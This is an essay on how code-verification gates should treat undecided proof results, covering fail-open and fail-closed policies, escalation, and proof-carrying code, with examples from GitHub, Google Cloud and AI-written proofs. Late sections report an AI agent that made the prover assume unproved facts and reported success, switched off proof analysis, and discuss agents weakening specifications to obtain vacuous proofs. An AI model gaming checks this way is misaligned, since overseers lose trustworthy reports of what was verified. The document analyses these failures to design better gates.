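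A proof gate can get stuck in the same way. If an upgrade makes the verifier crash on every input, the change that reverts the upgrade may itself need a proof before it can ship. Any fail-closed gate therefore needs a repair path that bypasses the gate.

Failing open weakens security, though. Kubernetes (2022) points out that attackers can't bypass a fail-closed control by disabling it. It suggests a compromise in which critical controls fail closed and less critical ones may fail open.

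An attacker may not need to disable the control. Many webhooks use Open Policy Agent, a program that evaluates rules written by the operator. Styra's *Fail open mitigation* warns that inefficient rules can evaluate so slowly that the webhook misses its deadline. Under Ignore, the server then accepts the request without a decision. This is the closest parallel in Kubernetes to a solver timeout, because the check works correctly but runs out of time.

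Some teams get a fail-open gate without choosing one. KEDA is a Kubernetes add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program are running. According to KEDA's *Admission webhooks*, version 2.12 installed its webhooks with the fail-open setting, Ignore, which is the opposite of the Kubernetes default.

### How a skipped check can pass on GitHub

On GitHub, a code-hosting service, a proposed change is called a pull request, and a repository's owners can require certain checks to pass before anyone merges it. The rules below come from two pages of GitHub's documentation as of July 2026, *Status checks* and *Troubleshooting required status checks*.

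| What happens to a required check | Effect on merging |
| --- | --- |
| It finishes as "neutral" | Counts as successful |
| A condition in the workflow skips the job | Reports "Success" and allows merging |
| GitHub skips the job because an earlier job failed | May not block merging |
| A file filter, branch filter or commit message skips the whole workflow | Stays "Pending" and blocks merging |
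| It finishes as "timed_out" | Usually needs someone to review it before merging |

A workflow might have two jobs, one that installs a verifier and another, called "prove", that runs it. The team requires only "prove" and assumes that no code can merge without a proof. If the download server is down, the installation fails and GitHub skips "prove", which depends on it. The skipped check may satisfy the requirement. The pull request can then merge even though the verifier never started and nobody on the team chose a fail-open policy. GitHub recommends a setting that makes the required job run even when an earlier one has failed, so that it can report the failure.

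Skipping the whole workflow, by contrast, can block a merge. If the team runs its proofs only when certain files change, a pull request that edits other files may wait indefinitely for a check that never starts. An administrator can fix this by moving the filter from the workflow to the job, so that the skipped check counts as passed. That is right for files that need no proof, but if the filter's condition is wrong, code that needs one can merge unchecked.

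GitHub's "timed_out" result applies to the check run, not the solver inside it. If the solver stops at its own limit and the script running it then exits normally, GitHub may receive "success", just as Wayne's script reported unsolved problems as true theorems. A developer who reports "unknown" as "neutral" because that seems honest also lets the code through.

The summaries that developers see can hide these differences. A test in Debian's copy of *pull_request_test.go* shows that GitHub's command-line tool counts both neutral and skipped checks as "Passing". The build service CircleCI, by contrast, announced in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* that it had dropped a plan to report skipped jobs as successful, partly because that could let changes bypass required checks. It decided to send GitHub no result for them instead.

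### Google Cloud's outage in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 a faulty runtime policy check disrupted Google Cloud, Gmail and many other Google services worldwide for about three hours. The check was not a proof gate, since it decided whether to serve each request to a running service. The outage is still relevant because Google responded by promising to make its checks fail open.

Google traced the outage to Service Control, a program that checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota (full incident report, reposted by Ventrata, an affected customer, in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation*, 2025). On 29 May Google added a new quota check and released it one region at a time. The release went smoothly because no policy yet used the new code. The code lacked proper error handling and had no feature flag, a switch that would have let Google enable it gradually (report also quoted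 in Willison, 2025).

On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered Google's systems, which copied it to every region within seconds. The blank fields caused a null pointer error in the new code, and Service Control crashed repeatedly. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished turning off the faulty code within 40. In the largest regions, the restarting programs overloaded a database, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google (2025) summarises the remedy as bypassing the quota check, which means engineers made it fail open by hand.

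Google promised to separate Service Control's functions so that it could still serve requests when one of its checks failed. It also said it would improve its static analysis and testing so that its software handles errors correctly and fails open where necessary.

The outage is a weaker argument for failing open in deployment gates than in runtime checks. When a runtime check fails closed, working services stop, but when a deployment gate fails closed, the current version keeps running and the main harm is usually delay. The type of check also matters. A quota check that fails open may let some customers exceed their allowance for a few hours, while an authorisation check that fails open may give strangers access to private data. Google did not distinguish between the two in its promise.

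A later incident suggests that Google does not apply the same remedy to every check. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 a configuration change to a safety filter caused errors in its Gemini AI models for almost two hours. Google listed better validation of changes and better alerts as remedies and did not mention letting requests through without the filter.

The June outage also exposes a weakness in the fail-open argument. Google relied on a staged release to catch faults, but the release never exercised the faulty code. The fault involved a null pointer, a type of error that tools such as Infer look for. Switching off the code worked quickly, but the failure had already spread around the world.

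### When the other safeguards are weaker

A fail-open gate is guaranteed to ship no more faults than before only if the team keeps its other checks. Having a verifier makes it tempting to cut them, especially when AI systems produce more code than people have time to review.

Let m be the share of faults that tests and review used to miss, and m′ the share they miss after the cuts. Let u be the share of faulty changes that the verifier leaves undecided. If the verifier refutes all the other faulty changes, and tests and review miss faults equally often in decided and undecided code, the share of faults that reaches production is u × m′. The team is worse off than before when

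u × m′ > m, or u > m / m′.

Suppose tests and review used to miss 10% of faults and now miss 30%. The team is worse off if the verifier leaves more than a third of faulty changes undecided. ESBMC timed out on about that share (34%) of the mostly AI-written programs in the study by Mahmud and colleagues, although that figure covers both faulty and correct programs. If the share is below a third, the team ships fewer faults overall, but a fault in an undecided change is still three times as likely to get through as it was before the cuts. The results may be worse than this, because code that is too complicated for the verifier may also be hard to test and review.

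Under a fail-open policy, an AI agent that keeps revising its code until the gate accepts it could end up with code that the verifier cannot analyse, without anyone intending this. The gate may then let through faults that the verifier would have caught in simpler code. A team can watch for this by checking whether the number of undecided results rises after it introduces the gate.

Some teams plan to ship undecided code and finish the proof later. Infer's first deployment suggests this plan is unreliable, because developers ignored almost all the issues reported by its nightly runs. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes a similar problem with warnings that arrive after a change has been merged into the main codebase. An engineer could have hundreds of tasks waiting, and important warnings got lost among trivial ones. An unfinished proof would probably get even less attention, because it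 doesn't identify a bug.

### Harm that a rollback cannot undo

Rollback is the last safeguard in the fail-open argument, and its value depends on the software. Facebook could repair its website several times a day by updating its own servers, but it released new versions of its mobile apps only once a week, and some people never installed them. An undecided null-pointer check was therefore riskier in the apps than on the website, which was one reason the company invested in tools to make its apps more reliable.

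Even on a server, a rollback restores the old code but not necessarily what the new code damaged. It cannot recall leaked private data, reverse a payment that has left the system, or repair a machine that a faulty controller broke. It also starts only after someone notices the problem. A crash is usually obvious, but *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* warns that an undetected security bug can lead to undetected exploits.

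Failing open is easiest to defend for a change such as a new web page layout, where faults are visible and the team can reverse the change within minutes. It is much harder to defend for code that controls access to medical records. If a proof about that code times out and the gate lets the code through, an attacker may copy the records long before anyone thinks to roll it back.

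## The case for passing undecided code to a further check

Fail-open and fail-closed gates each treat all undecided results the same way, whether the cause is a crashed machine, which a rerun would settle, or a missing lemma, which needs a better proof. Supporters of escalation argue that an undecided result should instead trigger a further check. If that check settles the case in ten minutes, the team avoids both blocking sound code and shipping faulty code, and uses only ten more minutes of computing.

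The argument depends on how often further checks produce an answer. It does not cover what to do with cases that none of them settle.

### An escalation procedure

The procedure below takes an undecided obligation, a deadline and a default action, here blocking the change. It first runs the automatic steps that take little compute. If any step proves the obligation, the gate records it as proved and stops. If any step finds a genuine counterexample, the gate blocks the change.

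1. Classify the cause from the verifier's own report. If a machine failed or the check never ran, fix that and start again. If the verifier could not read the code, go straight to step 3.
2. Run the same solver again with a larger budget or a different random seed.
3. Try another solver, or another verifier that reads the code in its own way.
4. Split the obligation into smaller ones.
5. Send it to an interactive prover such as Lean, where a person or an AI system writes the proof.
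6. Add a runtime check to the code and submit the new version.
7. Ask a named person to decide.
8. If the case is still open, or the deadline has passed, block the change.

| Step | Causes it can cure | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair and rerun | Infrastructure failure, check never run | The verifier works but cannot find a proof |
| Larger budget or new seed | Budget exhausted | Unsupported code, and most searches that finished without a proof |
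| Another solver or verifier | Budget exhausted, search finished without a proof, unsupported code | No available tool handles the construct |
| Splitting | Budget exhausted, analysis too coarse | Unsupported code |
| Interactive prover | Budget exhausted, search finished without a proof | The prover has no model of the code, or the property is false |
| Runtime check | Any cause, if the program can test the condition as it runs | Stopping or refusing is itself dangerous |
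| A person | A missing lemma or specification | Without a proof, the person can only accept the risk |

The random seed matters because a solver makes many arbitrary choices, such as which variable to try first. The solver may find a proof within a second using one order but reach the time limit using another.

Repeating a proof check until it passes is sound, although doing the same with a test is bad practice. Suppose a check wrongly accepts a faulty program with probability α on each independent attempt. The chance that it does so at least once in m attempts is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ, a formula that *Bounded Loops* gives for retries against a fallible gate. If α is 5%, the chance over ten attempts is about 40%. A correct solver never proves a false obligation, whatever its seed, so α is zero and the chance stays zero however many attempts are made.

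However, real solvers have bugs, and a gate that accepts an answer from any of five solvers is exposed to the bugs of all five. If the solvers produce proofs, checking those proofs with a small verified checker such as Keel removes much of that risk.

Splitting works because every execution either meets a condition A or does not. Instead of the formula E ∧ ¬P, the verifier checks E ∧ A ∧ ¬P and E ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬P. If neither has a solution, the original has none either. Splitting can help with the 800-byte buffer example, which the eBPF verifier could not prove safe. The first write has 801 possible lengths, from 0 to 800. If it is 300 bytes long, the second write starts at byte 300 and covers at most 500 bytes, so it ends by byte 800. A verifier that tracks only ranges can prove each case, but this takes 801 checks. The gate must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility, because a missing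 case leaves part of the obligation unproved.

A runtime check replaces the obligation with an easier one. Suppose a verifier can't show that an account balance never goes negative. The author adds a test that refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance, and the verifier then only has to show that the test precedes every withdrawal. If the surrounding code has a fault, a customer's payment may be refused, but the balance won't go negative. Refusing an operation works well for a bank account but poorly for a controller that has to keep a valve moving.

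### From SMT solvers to a proof assistant

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of one of these steps. Its system proves that control systems, such as those in robots, are stable or safe, but it does not verify program code. A language model proposes a certificate, a mathematical function whose properties guarantee safety or stability, and each certificate comes with several obligations.

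The system sends most obligations to SMT solvers, with a limit of 30 seconds each. If the solvers time out or return "δ-sat", the obligation goes to an AI agent that writes Lean proofs. A δ-sat result means that the solver dReal found a solution only to a slightly loosened version of the formula, so it has neither proved nor refuted the original. The agent has 900 seconds and at most six rounds. If it fails, the system marks the obligation unresolved and requests a different certificate from the first model. It tries at most five certificates and spends at most 2,400 seconds on each control system.

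One example shows why changing the method can help more than adding time. The certificate describes a disc of radius 1, and the obligation is to show that the system always moves inwards when it reaches the edge. That requires the following quantity to be positive whenever x₁² + x₂² = 1:

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + q·x₁x₂ + ⅖(1 + cos x₁)x₂², where q = −7/5 + x₁²/5.

Z3 and Yices do not support cosine. dReal does, but it needs bounds on the variables, and this problem sets none. cvc5 accepted the formula but timed out. The Lean agent succeeded on its third attempt, with a proof short enough to check by hand. On the circle, the first two terms add to at least 1, and the third is at least −7/10. The last term is never negative, because a cosine is never below −1. The total is therefore at least 3/10.

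The full system found and verified certificates for 81 of 105 control problems, compared with 57 when it used only SMT solvers and 60 when it used only Lean. SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 obligations in those 81 certificates, and Lean settled the other 43, including 13 that had timed out and 8 that had come back as δ-sat. When Cao and colleagues gave the solvers 900 seconds per obligation instead of 30, the number of certificates the solvers could verify alone rose only from 58 to 59.

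These numbers make escalation look somewhat better than it is. The comparison of time limits uses only certificates that the full system had already verified, so it doesn't measure how often Lean would settle an arbitrary timeout. The other 24 control problems stayed unresolved. Obligations from large programs may also be much longer than these formulas.

The results do support trying solvers first. The solvers verified all 41 certificates for systems built only from polynomials, in an average of 1.65 seconds. Lean alone verified 30 of them, in an average of 512 seconds.

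They also show that each step should pass its findings to the next. Cao and colleagues took 26 obligations for which the agent's first Lean proof had failed, and let it try again with different amounts of information. When told only that the proof had failed, the agent repaired 1 of the 26. It repaired 17 with the raw error output, and 21 with an organised report of the error, its location and what remained to be proved. A gate that forwards only the word "unknown" gives the next prover as little information as the agent had when it repaired 1.

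Throughout, the agent may write only the proof and cannot change the statement it has to prove. An audit also rejects proofs that contain placeholders or extra axioms. Without these restrictions, an AI system under pressure to close a case could prove something weaker and report success.

### Keeping a claim pending

*EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, a research system in which AI models search for better programs, mathematical constructions and proofs. Every check returns pass, fail or unresolved. A new candidate replaces the current best one only if all the required checks pass. If a check fails, the system rejects the candidate. If a check is unresolved, the claim stays pending and the current best stays in place.

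If the first version passed its checks, and only versions that pass can replace it, then the version in place at any time has passed. This guarantee is only as strong as the checks, as Guo and colleagues point out.

In a deployment gate, the current best is the version in production. A pending change doesn't ship, so the policy is fail-closed until the case is decided. Unlike plain blocking, the gate records the change as still awaiting a result, not as faulty. The guarantee also needs a verified starting point, which many production systems lack. Other changes merge while one is pending, so a proof that arrives late may cover a version that nobody plans to ship any more.

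Guo and colleagues tested their system without its admission step. Its average score on six tuning tasks fell from 77 to 40, on a scale that compares the variants with one another. This suggests the step is useful in their setting, but the test removed the whole step, so it doesn't show what the pending state contributes on its own.

EPOCH also treats a candidate program as failed if it exceeds its registered time limit, because the limit was part of the task, but treats a case as unresolved if the evaluator cannot start because a device is missing. A solver timeout fits neither description, because the limit applied to the checker instead of the code, and the checker started normally.

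### Who is responsible for a timeout

The narrow INCAPACITY verdict in *Bounded Loops* depends on who owns the file that caused the failure, because identical failures can need opposite responses. If an AI agent writes a data file that the gate cannot parse, the agent should get a message and another attempt. If the gate's own reference file has the same defect, nothing the agent does will help, and the run should stop. The files look the same, so the gate has to check who owns them, which it can do using each task's existing list of files that the agent may not touch.

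Before *Bounded Loops* adopted this rule, 24 of its project's checkers returned INCAPACITY when the worker's file was empty or malformed. The runs then ended, although a short error message might have let the worker fix the file.

The gate should now normally reject such a file, but the rule alone doesn't guarantee it, because some checks pass when there is nothing to check. One gate in the collection required a ledger to balance and every transaction to have a category. A worker could satisfy both conditions by deleting all the transactions.

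The ownership rule does not carry over to solver timeouts. *Bounded Loops* proves that exactly one of its three verdicts applies in every case, provided the gate always terminates and follows the rule. The proof covers checks that finish with a yes, checks that finish with a no, and checks that cannot finish because of a bad call or a broken file. A solver with a time limit always terminates, but it can stop without an answer even when every file is intact, and the proof does not cover that case.

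Assigning responsibility for an undecided result doesn't settle the verdict either. The formula comes from the author's code and from a specification that someone else may have written, while the team that runs the gate chose the solver and its budget. Changing the code, the specification, the solver or the budget might produce an answer.

The rule does work if the team has the gate check whether this solver proved the property within this budget, rather than whether the property holds. A timeout then counts as a no, and the verdict is REJECT. This is consistent, but it is the same as the fail-closed policy, and the author can no longer conclude from a REJECT that something is wrong with the code. *Bounded Loops* similarly advises gate designers to refuse by default whatever they cannot check.

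Elsewhere, *Bounded Loops* describes how its developers tested their safeguards by undoing fixes one at a time. Undoing one fix made the program run forever, so the test neither passed nor failed. The paper recommends giving such tests a deadline and recording an expired deadline as a separate outcome, never as a pass or a failure. That outcome is a better model for a solver timeout than INCAPACITY.

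A weaker version of ownership can still determine who looks at a timeout first. The gate can rerun the last version it proved, with the same verifier, machine and budget. If that version now times out too, the cause is probably in the tools, and the case should go to whoever maintains them. If it still passes quickly, something in the change made the proof harder, and the author is the best person to ask. This doesn't show that the author made a mistake, since even renaming a variable can slow a solver down. The gate should therefore try a few seeds before sending the case to anyone.

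### Which cases should reach a person

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) sends undecided cases directly to a person. It tests AI agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, running each agent many times and using statistics to reach a verdict of PASS, FAIL or INCONCLUSIVE. Its gate turns these verdicts into deploy, block or manual review. The gate also sends a deployment to manual review when the tests cover too little of the agent's behaviour. Bhardwaj, also the first author of *Bounded Loops*, reasons that teams may prefer to accept an inconclusive result under human oversight than to block every such deployment.

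A reviewer can plan further testing more easily after an inconclusive statistical test than after an undecided proof check. According to Bhardwaj, detecting a fall of 10 percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, while 30 are enough for a fall of 15 points or more. The reviewer can therefore estimate how small a fall more runs could detect and how much those runs would cost. No comparable formula gives the time a solver still needs, or whether it will ever finish.

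People have limited time for reviews, so it matters which questions reach them. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes a team at Salesforce that first sent engineers nearly every question its coding agents could not answer. Most of the answers were already in the code or its documentation. The team then separated lookups, which agents had to resolve with evidence, from judgments, which went to a person. After that, one feature needed a single human decision, and another piece of work needed none. Both examples come from the company's own account, and the checks were tests and reviews, not proofs.

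The same separation works for undecided proofs. An automatic step can check whether the library already contains the missing lemma or whether the previous version passed. Someone with the authority to sign a waiver should make the judgment about whether to run payment code for a week without a proof.

An AI reviewer should have less authority than that. In the Salesforce workflow, an AI judge may downgrade a passing result but can't upgrade a failed one. *Bounded Loops* proves that this kind of arrangement can't let through more bad changes than the fixed check alone, because a change must satisfy both the check and the model. The proof does not cover a model that rules on undecided cases, because there the fixed check has not passed and the model's opinion replaces it. An AI system can still help by writing a proof that a kernel checks, or by recommending that the code be blocked. If its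 opinion alone is enough to ship the code, a persuasive explanation can substitute for a proof.

### Deadlines and defaults

Critics object that escalation only postpones the choice between blocking and shipping. While a case waits, the pipeline is already doing one or the other, depending on whether the release is held until someone closes the case or goes out every Friday regardless. A team can think it has chosen a careful middle way when its scheduling rule already determines whether the code ships.

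In AgentAssay, the handling of one exit code can determine whether a change that needs review is blocked or shipped. The gate reports deploy as exit code 0, block as 1 and manual review as 2. Release pipelines normally treat any code other than 0 as a failure, so a change that needs review stays blocked until someone acts. But if a team configures code 2 as a warning, the change ships unless somebody reads the warning in time. The gate's settings limit the number of runs and the running time but include no deadline for the reviewer.

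The same difficulty appears in *Bounded Loops*. Its proof that runs always end excludes runs waiting for a person's approval, because limits on the machines can't limit how long a person takes.

The objection holds for escalation without a deadline. A team can answer it by setting a time limit for every step, and a default action, before the first case arrives. Suppose the team allows 15 minutes for the larger budget, 15 for a second solver, 30 for splitting, an hour for a Lean agent and 24 hours for a reviewer. One pass through these steps then takes at most 26 hours.

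Resubmission can defeat these limits. If the reviewer returns the code and the author's edited version times out, the clock starts again. *Bounded Loops* handles a similar loop by allowing R rounds of repair for the whole run, which limits total attempts to R + 1 times the number allowed in one round. The counter has to be shared, because if each part of the system keeps its own, two parts can send work back to each other forever without either reaching its limit. With three resubmissions allowed, the procedure above takes at most 4 × 26 = 104 hours, plus the author's editing time. That is far too long for an urgent security fix, which needs a shorter deadline or an early waiver.

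The pipeline must also enforce the deadline. All 69 tasks in the *Bounded Loops* collection declared a time limit, but the software compared it with the clock only between attempts. One task with a 120-second limit ran for more than 300 seconds. *Bounded Loops* recommends asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement. A team can test an escalation gate by deliberately leaving a case unanswered and checking whether the default takes effect at the deadline.

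The default when a review deadline passes can differ between kinds of code, depending on whether a rollback could undo a failure. Shipping by default is a fail-open policy with a delay, and its risk grows with the number of undecided changes. If AI agents submit these changes faster than reviewers can read them, deadlines pass and the code ships without the review that was supposed to justify the policy.

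## The case for making the author supply the proof

Blocking, shipping and escalating are all ways to respond after the gate has searched for a proof and failed to find one. If the author must submit a proof with the change, the gate only has to check that proof. The check has two possible results, "valid proof" and "no valid proof", and the gate blocks any change without a valid proof.

The policy relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A general solver may search forever on the cubes example, but Lean's kernel checks the finished proof step by step and then stops.

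### Proof-carrying code

George Necula described this arrangement in 1997 and called it proof-carrying code. He had in mind a computer that must decide whether to run a program from an untrusted source, much as the Linux kernel does with eBPF programs.

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only its own memory.
2. The author writes a program and proves, by any method, that it obeys the policy.
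3. The receiver derives, from the program and the policy, a formula whose truth guarantees that the program is safe.
4. A small checker confirms that the attached proof establishes that formula.

Because the receiver derives the formula itself, an author can't pass the check with a valid proof of something irrelevant. If someone alters the program in transit, the receiver derives the formula from the altered version and refuses the program if the proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered program is safe too.

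The receiver has to trust only the checker and the code that derives the formula. The 13 bugs in BCF's checker show that even this small part can have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's kernel has several versions in different programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

When the author has to supply the proof, failed searches happen before anything reaches the gate. When Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. According to Anthropic's *formalizing fermats last theorem*, the agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of the theorem statements and helped them choose what to prove next. A gate that received the result would have had to check only the valid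 proof, not the failed attempts.

"No valid proof" can still mean that the property is false, that it is true but the author could not prove it, or that the author never tried. The policy is therefore a form of fail-closed, but it lets the author use any prover and take any amount of time. It also makes the outcome more predictable, because a stored proof that passed yesterday will pass today with the same checker, even if an upgraded solver would now time out on the obligation.

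### When the checker runs out of time

Checking takes longer as proofs grow. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, about 17 million lines long, that he had found with Claude's help. Two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof within two days. Lean's official kernel had accepted each of the 175,187 modules separately, but two further checks with that kernel were still running when ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* appeared.

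A checker with a time limit can therefore end undecided too. Blocking the change is easier to defend here than after a solver timeout, because the author can run the same checker before submitting and can shorten or split a proof that takes too long. For this to work, the gate's limits on proof size and checking time have to be public.

### What AI does to the cost

The oldest objection to this policy is that proofs take too long to write. Experts can verify software by hand, but Metz estimates in *Cyber Defence* that this takes years, and few teams could demand that much time from everyone who submits a change.

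AI systems have cut that time sharply in several projects. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line correctness proof for CertiRocq, a verified compiler, that Claude Opus 4.6 produced in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the same researcher several months by hand. The post also mentions a 39,000-line proof about the Move programming language, finished in less than a month, and a mathematical proof for which the model generated 258 of 260 lemmas. People are more likely to publish successes than failures, so these cases do not show how often an AI author succeeds.

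Some developers now write code and proof together from the start. A researcher at zkSecurity has AI agents write assembly code for RISC-V processors and prove it correct in Lean. The researcher had wanted to try this since reading a paper about it roughly ten years earlier, but having to write the proofs by hand was an obstacle.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced a much larger effort. Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes.

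Claude turned existing fuzz tests, which feed inputs to a library, into specifications for 239 entry points. Each specification requires the compiled program to exit normally on inputs under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, checked the proofs against their specifications (РБК-Україна, *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*).

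The work also uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed, and Claude fixed bugs and proved the corrected versions. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. The proof would have missed it if the limit on input size had been slightly lower.

Since the proofs are about machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler. But they cover only single-threaded RISC-V programs in a model of Linux. If a team ships the same library for an Intel server, the instructions are different and the proof doesn't apply to them.

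The 239 entry points are all ones that Claude succeeded in proving, so calculating an undecided rate would also require the number it tried and failed to prove. The line count is a poor guide to how much computing the work took, because it omits abandoned attempts. РБК-Україна reports that Anthropic expects better models and reused proofs to make such work much cheaper, which suggests that cost still limits who could require it at a gate.

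### AI agents that write Ada until the prover accepts it

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents reached complete proofs for a collection of security software. The agents wrote encryption routines, network protocols and a chat client in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for formal analysis.

The agent writes tests, then contracts that state what each procedure requires and guarantees, and then the code. It runs the tests and GNATprove, and assigns each unproved check one of five causes: a real bug, a missing contract, a weak loop invariant (a statement that must hold on every pass through a loop), a missing statement of what the code leaves unchanged, or a limit of the prover. The agent tries easier repairs first, such as tighter types and extra lemmas, and raises the solvers' resource limits only if those fail. A human supervisor gave general directions but wrote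 no code, contracts or proof steps.

All 49,280 obligations in the collection were eventually proved, including 5,039 for a human-written hash map. The SMT solvers could not settle a lemma about byte positions and an identity about rearranging bits, so the agent proved both in the interactive prover Isabelle. No obligations remained unproved partly because the agent kept revising until the checks passed. The total does not show how many checks timed out along the way.

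For FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, the agent needed roughly six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation and proof. Philipp estimates a saving of 20 to 40 times but calls the comparison only illustrative.

In this arrangement, unlike Necula's, GNATprove has to search for most of the proofs again on every run, guided by the agent's annotations, and a full run takes hours. This matters to a gate because a slower machine or a new solver version could turn a proved obligation into a timeout. The two Isabelle proofs avoid this problem because a kernel only has to check their steps.

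### Asking only questions that solvers can answer

A team can also keep undecided results rare by limiting the questions it asks a solver. Amazon Web Services does this for access policies, the rules that determine who may use which files and services. In *Zelkova*, Dunham describes a system that translates a policy and a question about it, such as whether unauthenticated users can reach a resource, into a query for several SMT solvers.

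In such a policy, a request succeeds if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "deny" rule does. To find out whether strangers can get in, the solver looks for a request r that satisfies

stranger(r) ∧ allow(r) ∧ ¬deny(r).

If the answer is "unsat", no stranger can get in. The rules match names against patterns and compare values such as dates and network addresses. They contain no loops, so the halting problem does not arise, and they do not need equations like the one about cubes.

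Five years after its launch, Zelkova was processing more than a billion queries a day. If one in 10,000 were undecided, at least 100,000 queries a day would go unanswered, so even Zelkova needs a rule for timeouts. The restriction also limits what a proof covers. For example, a proof that strangers can't read a file does not show that the application that reads it keeps the contents private.

### Valid proofs of weak specifications

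The main objection, as with blocking, is that an author who controls the specification can weaken it to get a proof. A vacuous proof is a valid proof of a specification that places no real constraint on the code. *Verified but Vacuous* gives the example of a method that should return the largest number in a list but whose specification only requires the result to be at least zero. A method that always returns 0 meets that specification, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

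A vacuous proof produces a false "proved", which is a different failure from an undecided result. The checker finishes, and its result is correct for the property it was given. The gate then ships the change without applying any rule for undecided results.

The same study tested how much an acceptance rate can conceal by rerunning a published method in which a language model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes Dafny programs for translation into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 simple programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition (a statement of what the result must satisfy), and only 1.9% had one that referred to anything defined in the separate specification. On two other problem sets, that share was 2.7% and 2.3%.

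The proofs counted in the 98% were not necessarily all vacuous, because a postcondition written directly into the method, such as "the result is twice the input", can be meaningful without referring to the specification. The example the model had to imitate had no postcondition either. It contained expected results, which Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. The model was following its instructions, so the figures are evidence about the measure rather than about cheating.

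Philipp observed the agent evading proof checks. Early in the project, the agent could not prove some obligations in ML-KEM, another encryption scheme, so it inserted a command that makes the prover assume a fact without proof, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and the agent's instructions now forbid this. Later the agent switched off proof analysis for many parts of the code. Banning that completely was impractical because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

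Pressure to eliminate undecided results makes such evasions more attractive. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, the verifier left 288 undecided, 8 of them faulty. Suppose a manager demands an undecided rate of zero, and the authors weaken their specifications until all 288 pass. The gate then ships the 8 faulty changes and records them as proved. A fail-open gate would also ship them, but it would leave a list of the 288 undecided changes to review later.

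| How the author clears an unproved check | What the gate receives | What the gate can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds a lemma or a loop invariant | A real proof | Accept it |
| Makes the prover assume the missing fact | "Proved" | List every assumption in the change |
| Switches off analysis for the code | No obligation | Compare the obligations with those of the last version |
| Weakens or removes the postcondition | "Proved" | Give someone else control of the specification |
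| Limits the inputs that the proof covers | "Proved" for fewer inputs | Require a proof that every caller respects the limit |

### Who writes the specification

The binding check from *Verified but Vacuous* is a quick first defence, taking less than 10 milliseconds per component. It accepts a method only if at least one postcondition mentions a predicate or function from the separate specification. In an internal audit of VCG, the researchers' own system, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed this check.

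The check can't detect a weak specification, so even a predicate that is always true would pass. VCG now requires every component to pass the check. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Weak specifications probably explain some of these failures, but errors in translation or in the tests could also cause them.

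A stricter method, Post2Exe, turns the postcondition into a small program and tests whether that program accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Of 1,316 programs that had both a proof and passing tests, only 535 (41%) passed Post2Exe and three other checks.

Taking the specification from a source that the author doesn't control removes more of the temptation. Anthropic and Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, although Claude converted them. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool for translations between Rocq and Lean that uses the original code to generate a theorem any valid translation must satisfy. AI models working on their own produced verified translations of 97% of 1,276 statements, leaving about 40. This works because the original code defines what counts as correct, but most new code has no original.

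Anthropic also tested how much it helps a model to be given the rule that the code must obey. It gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs and asked it to find them by attempting informal correctness proofs. The model found all 21 when it was given the rule and 8 when it had to infer it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). No kernel checked those arguments, and newer models had memorized many of the older bugs from training. Still, the gap suggests that an AI author will often miss the property that matters if it has to guess the specification.

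Tests remain necessary even after a complete proof. In Philipp's collection, the agent swapped two fields in the code that calculates an encryption key for SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins. Every proof obligation passed because none covered the order of the fields. The error appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. For every protocol in the collection, the proofs ruled out run-time errors such as overflows but did not show that the protocol worked correctly.

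A program can satisfy a strong theorem and still have faults. *who watches the watchers* describes a compression program with a Lean proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any input under a gigabyte. Two functions that copied the data unchanged would also satisfy that theorem. An AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs. It found two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026).

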